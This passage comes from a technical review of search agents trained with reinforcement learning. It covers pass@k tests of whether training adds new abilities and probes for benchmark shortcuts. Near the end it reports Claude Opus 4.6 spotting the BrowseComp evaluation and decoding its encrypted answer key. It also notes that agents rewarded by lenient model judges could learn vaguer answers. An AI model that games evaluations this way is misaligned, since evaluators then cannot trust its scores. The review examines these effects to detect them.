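LegalSearch-R1 was trained and tested in Chinese, so it offers no evidence about transfer between languages. Comparing scores on BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart doesn't measure transfer either, because the two sets contain different questions. A proper test would ask the agent the same questions in both languages, with equivalent documents in each.

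### From short answers to long reports

Jin and colleagues also trained agents to write longer answers, using F1 as the reward. They trained on ASQA, a set of ambiguous questions, and tested on ELI5, which asks for explanations in plain language. Under GRPO, the 7B model's F1 on ASQA was 50.4% when trained with search and 43.7% when trained the same way without it. On ELI5, it was 27.5% with search and 28.0% without, both well above the 20.2% of an untrained model given retrieved passages. The 3B and 14B models followed the same pattern. The advantage from searching did not carry over to ELI5, so the trained models probably did better there because they had learned to write in a way that overlaps more with the reference answers.

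Going from short answers to full research reports is a larger step. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) took agents trained mainly on short answers, tested them on four test sets that require long answers, and compared them with the paper's own 8B agent, which was trained on long answers.

| Agent | ScholarQA (science) | HealthBench | ResearchQA | DeepResearchBench (general) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
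| Search-R1, 7B | 22.2 | −0.1 | 27.9 | 9.5 |
| ASearcher, 7B | 26.9 | −13.0 | 19.4 | 7.8 |
| WebExplorer, 8B | 42.5 | 33.7 | 64.8 | 36.7 |
| Tongyi DeepResearch, 30B | 46.5 | 46.2 | 66.7 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained, with search tools | 57.2 | 5.9 | 46.3 | 18.2 |
| DR Tulu, after training on examples | 72.3 | 38.1 | 68.5 | 39.0 |
| DR Tulu, after reinforcement learning | 88.3 | 52.8 | 75.7 | 45.4 |

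HealthBench deducts points for harmful content, so scores can fall below zero. On ScholarQA, even the untrained Qwen3-8B beats Tongyi DeepResearch, but part of the score is for citations, which none of the earlier open agents produced. Their training had not rewarded citations, whereas DR Tulu's reward included a bonus for them as well as a checklist of what each answer should contain.

The last three rows show one model at successive stages of training. Reinforcement learning raised its scores by 6.4 to 16.0 points over training on examples alone. Because the model was trained to write reports, this doesn't show how much an agent would gain or lose from training on short answers. Search-R1's lower scores don't show this either, because it started from an older model than Qwen3-8B.

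An agent that writes poor reports may still search well. WebThinker, a 32B agent, averaged 28.9 when it wrote reports in the ordinary way and 50.2 when a fixed program guided the same weights through the process. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) similarly describes Tongyi DeepResearch as strong at using tools but less specialized in writing reports.

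DR Tulu's choice of tools varied with the subject. It used paper search for 90% of its calls on ScholarQA, while on DeepResearchBench about 55% of its calls went to web search and browsing. Shao and colleagues present this as learned behavior, but the agent may have learned it by imitating GPT-5 trajectories before reinforcement learning. Comparing its tool use just before and after reinforcement learning would show how much that training contributed.

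## Repeated-sampling tests of whether training adds new abilities

Training may raise an agent's score by adding new abilities or only by making it more reliable. Pass@k, the chance of at least one correct answer in k attempts, can help distinguish the two. In mathematics, the base model usually catches up with the trained one when both get many attempts. A 2026 study of a small search agent reports the opposite, but its main result depends on six questions.

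### How pass@k works

Suppose a model answers one question correctly in 10% of attempts and another in 2%, and training changes these rates to 60% and 0%. Average accuracy (pass@1) rises from 6% to 30%. But with 256 attempts at each question, the base model would almost certainly solve both, while the trained model would solve only the first, so training lowers pass@256.

An estimate from just $k$ attempts per question is noisy. Researchers usually sample a larger number $n$, count the correct attempts $c$, and calculate the chance that $k$ attempts picked at random from the $n$ include a correct one:

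$$\text{pass@}k=1-\frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}$$

The fraction is the share of all possible sets of $k$ attempts that contain no correct one. If two of five attempts are correct and $k=2$, three of the ten possible pairs contain only wrong attempts, so pass@2 is 0.7. When $k=n$, the estimate is 1 if any attempt succeeded and 0 if none did.

A high pass@256 is of little use to someone who can't tell which of the 256 answers is right, so a model that answers correctly in one attempt is valuable even if it has learned nothing new. Pass@k also counts lucky guesses. An agent that picks at random when asked which of two films came out first will almost certainly be right at least once in 64 attempts.

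### The evidence from mathematics

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. In all three, the trained models were ahead when each model had a few attempts, but the base models caught up or overtook them at tens or hundreds. One run followed Qwen2.5-7B through 450 training steps, with these results on held-out problems from the collection it trained on:

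| Training steps | pass@1 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

After training, accuracy nearly tripled, but the share of problems that the model could solve at least once fell by five percentage points. On 30 problems from a 2024 mathematics competition, a base model solved 23 and its trained version solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. Yue and colleagues conclude that training makes the model more likely to produce solutions it could already find, but does not add new ones.

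They also tested two other explanations. To rule out lucky guesses, they read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest grade-school problems, and found at least one sound solution from the base model for 24 of 25 problems. To check whether the trained model had merely become less varied, they raised its sampling temperature until its outputs were about as varied as the base model's, but it still solved fewer problems. However, a model that had learned from a stronger model's written solutions consistently solved more problems than the base model.

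Later work on mathematics mostly reaches the same conclusion. Rath (2026), in *What pass@k Cannot Measure*, found that a model trained with GRPO was statistically indistinguishable from its starting checkpoint on hard problems. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) argues that if the goal is to solve as many problems as possible at least once, most updates in a typical run are already overtraining.

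Yue and colleagues left open whether agents that interact with an environment over several turns would be different. They might be, because improvements at each step compound. Suppose a question takes four steps, and the base model gets each one right 10% of the time. It gets all four right once in 10,000 attempts, so 64 attempts would solve the question with a probability of about 0.6%. If training raises the success rate of each step to 50%, the model gets all four right in 6.25% of attempts, and 64 attempts would solve the question with a probability of about 98%. The trained model would seem to have a new ability in any test with a practical number of attempts, even though the base model could already perform every step.

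### A search agent with 64 attempts

*Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to search. It extends pass@k to pass@(k,T), where T is the maximum number of search rounds per attempt. The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and an exact-match reward on 200 HotpotQA questions. Half were *comparison* questions, which need two independent searches, and half were *bridge* questions, in which the second search depends on the result of the first. They trained another copy of the model on example trajectories for the same questions. They built these trajectories by filling in a template with the annotated evidence.

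Each question came with ten paragraphs, two of them relevant, and each search returned the one paragraph that best matched the query's words. With five searches, an agent could read half the paragraphs. The test therefore measures linking two facts much more than finding documents.

All three models then attempted 100 new questions of each type and 100 mathematics problems without search, 64 times each. The results for the questions with search are from runs of up to five rounds.

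| Questions | Attempts | Base | Reinforcement learning | Supervised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | 1 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 27.4% |
| | 4 | 53.5% | 54.1% | 48.9% |
| | 16 | 67.5% | 69.0% | 64.1% |
| | 64 | 77% | 81% | 73% |
| Comparison | 1 | 18.6% | 27.8% | 39.8% |
| | 4 | 43.4% | 60.3% | 67.9% |
| | 16 | 69.0% | 79.8% | 80.8% |
| | 64 | 82% | 86% | 85% |
| Mathematics | 1 | 42.5% | 43.3% | 42.7% |
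| | 64 | 84% | 84% | 89% |

On bridge questions, the base model scored slightly higher than the reinforcement learning model with one attempt, but four points lower with 64. This reverses the pattern in mathematics, and Zhai and colleagues conclude that training on tool use "genuinely enlarges the agent's capability boundary" when one search depends on another. On comparison questions, the trained model's lead shrank from 17 points with four attempts to four points with 64, which looks more like the mathematics results.

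The bridge result can't explain why agents such as Search-R1 score higher after training, because this agent's single-attempt accuracy didn't rise. The agent also made only 16,000 attempts during training, compared with about 460,000 in the 450-step mathematics run, so any narrowing may not have had time to develop.

On the comparison questions, raising the limit from two rounds to five lowered the base model's single-attempt accuracy from 31.6% to 18.6%, while the trained model's barely changed, from 29.9% to 27.8%. Zhai and colleagues offer a proof that extra rounds can't lower the score, but it assumes that the agent acts the same way whatever the limit. Perhaps the base model kept searching when it could have answered, and training taught it to stop. If so, the trained model's single-attempt lead with five rounds came from handling the extra rounds better, since it had no lead with two.

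### Six questions

Of the 100 bridge questions, both the base model and the reinforcement learning model solved 76. Five were solved only by the trained model and one only by the base model. If training made no difference, each of these six would be equally likely to go either way, and the probability of a split at least this uneven would be

$$2\times\frac{\binom{6}{5}+\binom{6}{6}}{2^6}=\frac{14}{64}\approx0.22$$

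Chance alone would produce such a result more than one time in five.

The comparison with supervised training gives stronger evidence. The reinforcement learning model solved nine bridge questions that the supervised model missed, and missed one that the supervised model solved. A split at least this uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.02. However, this was the most uneven of several comparisons, and each method had only one full training run. Zhai and colleagues also claim that supervised training reduced what the model could do. That claim is based on the supervised model gaining three questions and losing seven relative to the base model, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance with a probability of about 0.34.

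Neither trained model had practised mathematics, yet the supervised one solved five mathematics problems that the base model missed, and it still solved every problem the base model had solved. Its 200 search examples are unlikely to have taught it new mathematics, so a gain of the same size on bridge questions is not enough on its own to show that training added a new ability.

Zhai and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by simulating new attempts at each question, using the success rate they had observed. A question that a model failed 64 times therefore always goes unsolved in the simulation, while one that it solved once goes unsolved more than a third of the time, so the simulated totals are too low. For the reinforcement learning model, they average 77.2, with a 95% interval of 74 to 80 that excludes the 81 questions it solved. The simulation also leaves out differences between training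 runs. A checkpoint of the same agent from 150 steps earlier solved 78 questions, so a small amount of extra training changed the total by nearly as much as the whole reported effect.

Even a reliable gap at 64 attempts wouldn't prove that the base model can't solve the questions it missed. A model that succeeds 1% of the time fails 64 times in a row with probability $0.99^{64}$, or about 53%. Even a model that succeeds 4.5% of the time would fail all 64 times about one time in 20. The base model's total was also still rising. With three rounds allowed, it solved five more questions with 64 attempts than with 32.

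A follow-up could give the base model 1,000 more attempts at each of the five questions that only the trained model solved. If the base model's success rate on a question were 1%, it would almost certainly solve that question at least once. The study already included 32,000 attempts per model for each type of search question, so another 5,000 would add relatively little computation.

### Better queries or better reading?

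Zhai and colleagues read the trajectories for those five questions. The base model usually found the first fact but failed to build on it. It rephrased the first question, made its second query too specific, or picked the wrong name from the result. The trained model started with nearly the same query but copied the right name into its second.

This is a failure of both reading and searching, because the agent has to understand one result to write the next query. But the abstract attributes the improvement to how the agent uses retrieved information rather than to what it searches for. Three more tests are relevant to that claim.

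The first analysis measured how surprising the base model found 200 of the trained model's successful bridge trajectories, using *perplexity*. A perplexity of 2 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The base model's perplexity was 2.07 on the queries and 3.08 on the reasoning and answers, and Zhai and colleagues infer that training mainly changed the agent's reasoning. But queries largely repeat names from the question or the results, so they should be easier to predict whichever model writes them. The supervised model's trajectories had nearly the same ratio between the two perplexities, with 2.73 for queries and 3.93 for reasoning. The analysis lacks a comparison with the base model's perplexity on its own trajectories.

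The second test counted the distinct query sequences in 64 attempts at each bridge question. The base model averaged 40.1, the reinforcement learning model 45.5 and the supervised model 14.7. Copying a template evidently made the supervised model's searches much more uniform. Reinforcement learning didn't narrow the range of queries, although in CodeScout it did narrow the range of commands that code-search agents used.

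The extra variety suggests a simpler explanation for the main result. A model that varies its attempts more will often do slightly worse with one attempt and better with 64, as happened on bridge questions. Sampling the base model at a higher temperature might have the same effect. Zhai and colleagues sampled only at temperature 0.7, and they list testing a range of temperatures among the most important experiments still to run.

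In the third test, they took the queries and results from each model's successful trajectories, removed the reasoning, and had either model write the final answer.

| Queries from | Answer from | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Base | Base | 10 of 77 |
| Base | Trained | 11 of 77 |
| Trained | Base | 12 of 81 |
| Trained | Trained | 12 of 81 |

Swapping in the trained model's queries makes slightly more difference than swapping in its answers. Zhai and colleagues describe this as a mild tilt towards planning the searches, which is the opposite of what their abstract emphasizes. But the differences amount to one or two answers, too few to support either reading. The test also worked badly, because both models got about six in seven answers wrong even though every set of results came from a trajectory that had ended in a correct answer. Something in the new prompt, which had no room for written reasoning,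 must have made the task much harder.

There was also no sign that training taught the agent to search for longer. Both models had nearly reached their highest totals after two rounds, with 76 questions for the base model and 80 for the trained one. Three more rounds added one question each. This is expected because bridge questions need two searches, so the study can't show whether training helps an agent sustain a longer search.

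Zhai and colleagues also tried a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a set of paragraphs that no other attempt in the batch had retrieved. A memory conflict on their shared computers stopped the run after 700 of 1,000 steps. That agent solved 78 bridge questions, gaining four and losing three relative to the base model. The main agent solved the same number at step 850, so the unfinished run is weak evidence about whether the bonus helps.

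Their overall explanation is that training shifts probability among strategies the base model already had and adds few new ones. If so, the base model should also solve the five extra questions with enough attempts, and the disagreement with Yue and colleagues is smaller than it looks. Both groups describe training as making existing behavior more likely, but they differ on whether the base model's chance of success was already high enough for it to succeed within the number of attempts allowed.

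### Longer tasks and other tools

The closest thing to a replication used longer tasks, but none involved search. In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters to write code, call functions, query databases, cross a grid and use a computer terminal. With up to 128 attempts per task, the trained models outperformed their base models on all five kinds of task. Two other model families gave the same result on one kind of task each. These results support the claim that training gives agents new abilities, and they cover a much broader range of tasks than the six HotpotQA questions.

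The advantage depended on having enough turns. The table shows the 8B model's pass@8 before and after GRPO training, at different shares of a ten-turn budget.

| Turns allowed | Code, base → trained | Databases, base → trained |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 42.8% → 31.5% | 29.8% → 27.0% |
| 50% | 51.6% → 54.5% | 34.9% → 40.5% |
| 75% | 54.6% → 60.8% | 37.6% → 45.7% |
| 100% | 56.8% → 66.5% | 40.8% → 49.4% |

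To find out why, Zhu and colleagues put the 4B base and trained models in identical situations and scored their next actions. The trained model did better in only 46.8% of situations in the coding task and 42.8% in the grid task. After a deliberately inserted mistake, it did better in 67.3% of coding situations and 65.7% of grid situations. When both models continued from the mistake to the end of the task, the trained model succeeded 38.5% of the time in coding, compared with 22.9% for the base model, and 51.3% of the time in the grid, compared with 38.6%. The trained model had mainly learned to recover from errors, which requires extra turns.

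Search agents might learn the same thing, for example by rewording a query that found nothing. But the coding agent is told which tests its program fails, and a search engine gives no such signal. A page that supports a wrong answer can look just like one that supports the right answer, so a search agent can miss its mistake and get no practice recovering from it.

Zhu and colleagues also found that the trained model's individual terminal actions were fairly likely under the base model, but that the whole sequence was far less likely under the base model than under the trained one. This fits the four-step example, in which familiar steps form a chain that the base model almost never completes. However, part of the gap may come from differences in wording, because the calculation for whole sequences includes the model's written reasoning.

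Using a tool isn't enough to produce the effect. In *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement*, Deng, Chen and colleagues (2025) gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a program that runs code and tested it on competition mathematics. Both the base model and a version trained with the tool solved more problems with it than without it. But as the number of attempts grew, the base model again matched or overtook the trained one. *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning* (2025) also reports that tools let a model solve problems it can't solve with text alone, but it compares models with and without tools.

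For search, access to the tool also seems to matter far more than training. In the HotpotQA experiment, with 64 attempts per question, the base model solved 3 of the 100 bridge questions without search and 77 with it. Training added four more. The 3 probably understates what the model remembers, because its instructions described a search tool it couldn't use, and it may often have tried to search instead of answering.

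Deng and colleagues also found that supervised training increased the number of competition problems a model could solve, whereas the supervised search agent solved fewer bridge questions than its base model. This is probably because their model trained on long solutions from a much stronger model, while the search agent copied a short template. The quality of the examples matters here, as it does in a cold start, so the HotpotQA result doesn't apply to supervised training in general.

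No study appears to have repeated the test on a search agent with a larger model, a real search engine or questions that take dozens of searches. Zhai and colleagues suggest applying it to published agents such as Search-R1. Search-R1 would be a better subject than their own agent because training clearly raised its single-attempt accuracy. With a full copy of Wikipedia, the base model would also have to find the right documents among millions of passages, so its occasional successes might be much rarer than they were with ten paragraphs.

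## Probes for benchmark shortcuts

An agent's score can rise without the agent searching any better. The agent may remember the answer, guess it from the form of the question, word it the way the scoring program expects, get a wrong answer past a lenient judge, or find the benchmark's answers online. Researchers can test for each shortcut with a probe that removes it or measures how much it raises the score.

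| Shortcut | Why the score rises | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | the model already knows the answer | remove useful search results, for the trained and the untrained model |
| Question form | few answers are plausible, or one fact is enough | allow one search, or show only some of the necessary paragraphs |
| Answer style | training teaches the wording that the metric accepts | score the same answers by meaning, or have one fixed model write them all |
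| Lenient judge | the judge accepts vague or wrong answers | give the judge answers known to be wrong and count how many it accepts |
| Answers online | a web page contains the question and its answer | find such pages in the trajectories, block them and repeat the test |

### How much memory can supply

The 7B agent that Jin and colleagues trained with random passages soon stopped searching, so its score is close to its *closed-book accuracy*, the share of questions it can answer from memory. The table compares this agent with the one that had their best search engine.

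| Set | Random passages | Good retrieval | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 49.4% | 63.8% | 77% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 26.9% | 38.2% | 70% |
| Bamboogle | 23.4% | 42.4% | 55% |
| HotpotQA | 21.7% | 43.3% | 50% |
| NQ | 23.7% | 48.1% | 49% |
| PopQA | 17.7% | 45.7% | 39% |
| MuSiQue | 5.8% | 19.6% | 30% |
| Average | 24.1% | 43.0% | 56% |

The ratios indicate how much an agent can answer from memory on each set, but they don't separate the better agent's score into memory and search. Suppose that, out of 100 questions, one agent gets 24 right from memory and the other gets 43 right with good search results. If all 24 are among the 43, search was needed for only 19. If the two groups don't overlap, search was needed for all 43, and the second agent missed 24 questions that memory could have answered. The averages are consistent with either case, so distinguishing them requires comparing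 the agents' results question by question.

One of the two agents also learned to answer from memory during training, so it may recall more than the other would without its search engine. Memory can help an agent search even when it doesn't supply the answer. For example, an agent that remembers who directed a film needs only one search, instead of two, to find the director's nationality.

Lin and colleagues trained models without a search engine, so no irrelevant passages could distract them. The scores are averages over the same seven sets.

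| Model | Prompted to reason, no search | Trained without search | Trained with search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 23.1% | 38.1% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.0% | 29.6% | 40.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, raw | – | 27.6% | 39.4% |

Models trained with search scored 11 to 15 points higher than models trained without it. But training without search also helped, by 4.0 points for the 3B Qwen model and 7.6 for the Llama model. On NQ, the Llama model rose from 25.0% to 38.2% without seeing any search results. The search-trained Llama model scored 18.7 points higher than the untrained one, so comparing only those two would wrongly attribute the whole gain to search.

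### Training can improve recall

Some of that improvement may come from better-formatted answers, but reinforcement learning can also help a model recall facts it already holds. Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Reinforcement Learning Improves Traversal of Parametric Knowledge in LLMs*, using PopQA questions without search. To estimate roughly whether each fact had appeared in the model's training data, they counted how often the question's subject and answer occurred together in a large body of text.

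The training questions used facts whose subject and answer never occurred together, while the test questions used facts whose subject and answer often did. The model had failed all three attempts at every question in both sets. The two sets also covered different kinds of relation, so if the training questions asked about birthplaces, for example, the test questions did not.

After reinforcement learning, Qwen3-8B answered 10.1% of the test questions, up from 0%, and a 30B model answered 7.05%. After supervised training on the same facts, they answered 0.96% and 0.64%, respectively. The training questions didn't contain the tested facts, so the models must have become better at recalling what they had learned earlier.

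The 0% starting point slightly exaggerates the gain, because the test included only questions the model had just failed. A model that answers a question correctly 5% of the time will fail three attempts in a row 86% of the time, and would then score about 5% on a retest without any training. The supervised models are a rough control for this. They scored below 1%, which suggests that luck explains little of the gain, unless supervised training damaged their recall. Retesting the untrained model would show how much of the gain came from luck.

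Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to repeatedly training the model on answers it has just generated. One round of training on its correct answers raised recall to only 2.4%, while generating new answers throughout training raised it to 9.6%, almost as high as GRPO. Search agents also train on their own newly generated attempts, so their recall could improve as a by-product, and a closed-book test of the base model alone would miss this improvement.

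### What a memory filter lets through

To keep DeepResearcher from answering from memory during training, Zheng and colleagues dropped any question that the base model got right without search at least once in ten attempts.

If the model recalls an answer with probability $p$ on each attempt, the question survives the filter with probability $(1-p)^{10}$, which is 35% for $p=0.1$ and 60% for $p=0.05$. The agent then makes 16 attempts at the question during training. With $p=0.05$, there is a 56% chance that at least one would succeed from memory, and GRPO would reinforce that attempt. Training can also improve recall, so the model may later answer from memory some questions that it could not when the filter ran.

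The filter matches text, so if a model writes "United States" when the reference is "USA", the filter would treat it as not knowing the answer. It also can't detect partial knowledge, such as knowing the film's director but not the director's nationality. But it does catch many questions that are easy to guess. On a yes-or-no question, a model guessing at random would miss all ten attempts only once in 1,024 times.

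Zheng and colleagues describe applying the filter only to training questions. On their TriviaQA test questions, a model prompted to reason without search results answered 48.2% correctly, according to the model judge. The filter strengthens the incentive to learn to search, but a high test score can still depend heavily on memory.

### When one search is enough

A question that appears to need two steps may need only one. Suppose it asks what year the director of film X won a certain prize. If only one of the supplied paragraphs mentions a year and that prize, the reader can answer without learning who directed the film.

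Min, Wallace and colleagues (2019), in *Compositional Questions Do Not Necessitate Multi-hop Reasoning*, found that many HotpotQA questions can be answered without multi-step reasoning. Their single-step model reached an F1 of 67, comparable to the best multi-step models of the time. People who saw only some of the necessary paragraphs could still answer over 80% of the questions. Min and colleagues attribute this to redundant facts and to questions that ask for a specific type of thing, so that few candidates fit. Their tests concern reading, and the shortcut may be weaker when an agent has to find the right paragraph among millions, which is why they suggest testing with large and varied collections.

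The equivalent probe for a search agent is to search for the original question once and have an untrained model answer from the results. Zheng and colleagues included this probe among their baselines, along with the prompted agent Search-o1. In the table, all the systems that search used a local collection, and the Search-R1 agent started from the raw model. A model judge scored the answers.

| Set | No search | One search | Search-o1 | Search-R1 |
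|---|---|---|---|---|
| NQ | 32.0% | 59.6% | 57.4% | 60.0% |
| TriviaQA | 48.2% | 75.8% | 61.1% | 76.2% |
| PopQA | 15.0% | 48.8% | 42.4% | 47.0% |
| HotpotQA | 27.9% | 43.8% | 40.8% | 63.0% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 27.3% | 24.8% | 32.8% | 47.9% |
| MuSiQue | 7.4% | 10.0% | 21.3% | 27.5% |
| Bamboogle | 21.6% | 27.2% | 38.4% | 57.6% |

On the three single-step sets, one search with the original question does about as well as the trained agent. Search-R1 beats Search-o1 by 15 points on TriviaQA, but this doesn't show that it searches much better, because a single untrained search does just as well as Search-R1. The version of Search-R1 trained from the instruction-tuned model scored below a single search on all three sets.

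Search-R1 scores 17.5 to 30.4 points higher than a single search on the four multi-step sets, which is good evidence that it learned something about searching in several steps. HotpotQA is the easiest of the four to answer with one search. A single search gets 70% of Search-R1's score there, compared with 36% on MuSiQue.

2WikiMultiHopQA has a different weakness. A model gets more than a quarter of its questions right with no search results, and does slightly worse with one search. In Lin and colleagues' experiments, the 3B Qwen model answering directly, without search or written reasoning, scored 19.5% on this set and 8.1% on the supposedly simpler NQ. It may be guessing on questions that offer a choice, such as which of two people was born first. To measure this guessing directly, one could replace the names in such questions with invented ones and check how often the model still matches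 the original answer.

### Wording and lenient judges

Answer style can change a score by several points when the score depends on matching words. On NQ, Search-R1 leads Search-o1 by 10.9 points in F1 (45.4 to 34.5) but by only 2.6 in the judge's scores, so most of its F1 lead there seems to come from how it words its answers. On Bamboogle, the lead is 20.7 points in F1 and 19.2 in the judge's scores, so answer style can't explain it.

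Another way to remove the effect of answer style is to have one fixed model write every answer, as Jiang and colleagues did with Claude when they tested s3. Search-R1 still outperformed a single search on general questions, so style alone did not explain its lead.

Switching to a model judge has its own risk. If an agent is right on a share $s$ of questions and the judge accepts a share $a$ of its wrong answers, the reported score is

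$$s+a(1-s)$$

Suppose training raises true accuracy from 50% to 60%. If the judge accepts 10% of wrong answers, measured accuracy would rise from 55% to 64%, a gain of 9 points instead of 10. A judge that is equally lenient to all agents therefore raises their scores but shrinks the differences between them.

Training creates a false gain only if it makes the judge more likely to accept wrong answers. If true accuracy stays at 50% and the judge's acceptance of wrong answers rises from 10% to 20%, the score rises from 55% to 60%. An agent whose reward comes from a model judge, as in SciLENS, could learn to write vaguer or more confident answers. DeepResearcher was trained on F1, and GPT-4o-mini judged its answers only in testing, so it had no direct opportunity to learn what that judge would accept.

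A good probe tests whether the judge accepts wrong answers written in the trained agent's style. A researcher could change the name or year in the agent's correct answers, add answers that list several candidates, and count how many the judge accepts. Repeating this with the base model's answers would show whether training had made wrong answers more likely to be accepted.

### Finding the answers online

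On the live web, an agent may come across the test itself. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, studied six sets of medical questions, mostly with Tongyi DeepResearch. They distinguish three kinds of leak:

- The search results include links to sites that host the dataset or exam questions.
- A page contains the question, or text very close to it, but not the answer.
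- A page contains both the question and the correct answer.

They detected the first kind from web addresses, the second from text shared with the question, and the third with a language model. On a set fully labeled by humans, the model found 83.3% of the exposed answers and had no false positives, so the true rates may be somewhat higher than those in the table.

| Set | Questions | Answer exposed |
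|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% |
| MMLU, medical part | 544 | 7.7% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical part | 149 | 2.0% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% |

A link to a dataset site did not reliably help. On two of the six sets, the agent was less accurate when such links appeared in its results than when they didn't. An exposed answer helped far more. On MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was correct 19% of the time just before it saw one and 79% of the time on the next turn. (A turn with no tentative answer counts as wrong, which lowers the first figure.)

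The effect on the overall score is smaller than one would expect from these numbers. Web search raised accuracy on MedMCQA from 72.5% to 87.3%. Leaving out the questions with exposed answers lowers accuracy with search by about 2.5 points. If the agent would have done no better on those questions than it did without search, the leaks added about 5.4 points. By either estimate, most of the gain from search remains.

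Wang and colleagues put the inflation at up to 4% on questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level problems. The figure appears to be the difference between the agent's overall accuracy (24.8%) and its accuracy on questions for which no dataset link turned up (20.8%). But the detector found an exposed answer on only three of the 149 questions, which can add at most 2 percentage points. The two groups of questions may also differ in difficulty. Repeating the same questions with the leaking pages blocked would avoid both problems.

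Frequent exposure to leaked answers can also inflate scores very little. Google's Gemini Deep Research visited pages with the question and answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions, but it scored 99% with web search and 97% without. The commercial agent Valyu had no such leaks on MedQA, perhaps because it searches curated medical sources, but its leak rate was 78% on PubMedQA, whose questions come from medical abstracts. Finding the source abstract is a shortcut in a test of medical reasoning, but a test of search should reward it, while copying from an answer key is a shortcut in either test.

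Developers have also found their own agents obtaining the answers to BrowseComp, which its creators published in encrypted form. According to The Decoder, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.6 flagged a question's structure as unusual, identified the benchmark it came from, and located and decoded the answers. *Claude Opus 4.6 Breaks BrowseComp Benchmark by Deductive Reasoning* (2026), a blog post about the report, adds that one such attempt used about 40.5 million tokens, 38 times the median. It puts the rate of unintended solutions at 0.24% for a single agent and 0.87% for several agents working together.

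An anonymous summary, *Claude Opus 4.6 can hypothesize evaluation contexts and locate encrypted answer keys*, counts nine questions on which the model came across leaked answers in public sources and two on which it identified the benchmark. These 11 cases are 0.87% of the 1,266 questions, so they raised the model's score by less than one percentage point even if it would otherwise have got all of them wrong. The summary attributes the higher rate for multiple agents to their using more tokens, which gave them more chances to find leaked material. Training an agent to persist could also increase its exposure to leaked material.

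### Are hard browsing questions safe from memory?

BrowseComp-style questions combine obscure clues, and agents seem to need search to answer them. Liu and Zhu found that on questions where at least one agent had found a gold document, agents that found none were right only 2.2% of the time. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) reports similar results on BrowseComp-Plus. With the search tool still available but every document that supported the answer removed, six large open models solved between 2.3% and 9.4% of the questions in four attempts.

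Yet the same models solved between 19.7% and 44.5% of the questions in four attempts without a search tool. The two results are compatible because an agent can remember an answer and use search only to confirm it.

*LiveBrowseComp* treats the drop in accuracy when evidence is removed as a failure, arguing that a robust agent would keep a plausible answer even when its searches find no support. But an agent that withholds a remembered answer because it finds no support would also score zero. Counting abstentions separately from wrong answers would show how many models were misled and how many withheld answers they couldn't support.

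The best scores are also far higher than memory alone can explain. GLM 5.1 solved 23.3% of the questions from memory when it had four attempts, but in Liu and Zhu's test it answered 74.1% correctly in a single attempt with search. Starting from a guess is not always a shortcut either, since Kimi K2.6 reached the mountain bluebird by testing its guesses.

*LiveBrowseComp* reduces the role of memory by using 335 questions that each depend on an obscure fact published within the previous 90 days. Reviewers rejected any question that could be answered from older pages. Without search, every model tested scored below 2%. With search, 11 models scored between 28.0% and 43.2%, 14 to 36 points below their BrowseComp scores. Human searchers solved 31% of these questions and 30% of BrowseComp's, so the new questions don't seem to be harder to research. The agents also had fewer very short successful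 searches, as expected if they could no longer recall the answer before searching.

### Which benchmarks can support the claim

Among the usual question sets, MuSiQue gives the best evidence of better searching, because models do poorly on it when they answer from memory or search only once. Bamboogle is also useful, but it is small. A gain on HotpotQA or 2WikiMultiHopQA is more convincing when researchers also report how well the trained model does with no search and with a single search. PopQA can test whether an agent looks up obscure facts, but one search is usually enough to answer its questions. TriviaQA is weak evidence even for looking up obscure facts.

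The labelled documents in BrowseComp-Plus can show whether a higher score came with better retrieval, and its fixed collection keeps agents away from answer keys on the live web. With large models, it also needs a closed-book test. *LiveBrowseComp* protects best against answers recalled from memory, but only for models trained before its facts became widely available, so its questions will need replacing. Its published scores come from finished models, so they don't show whether reinforcement learning improved an agent's searching. To show that, someone would have to test the same model before and after training, using questions too recent for either version to remember.
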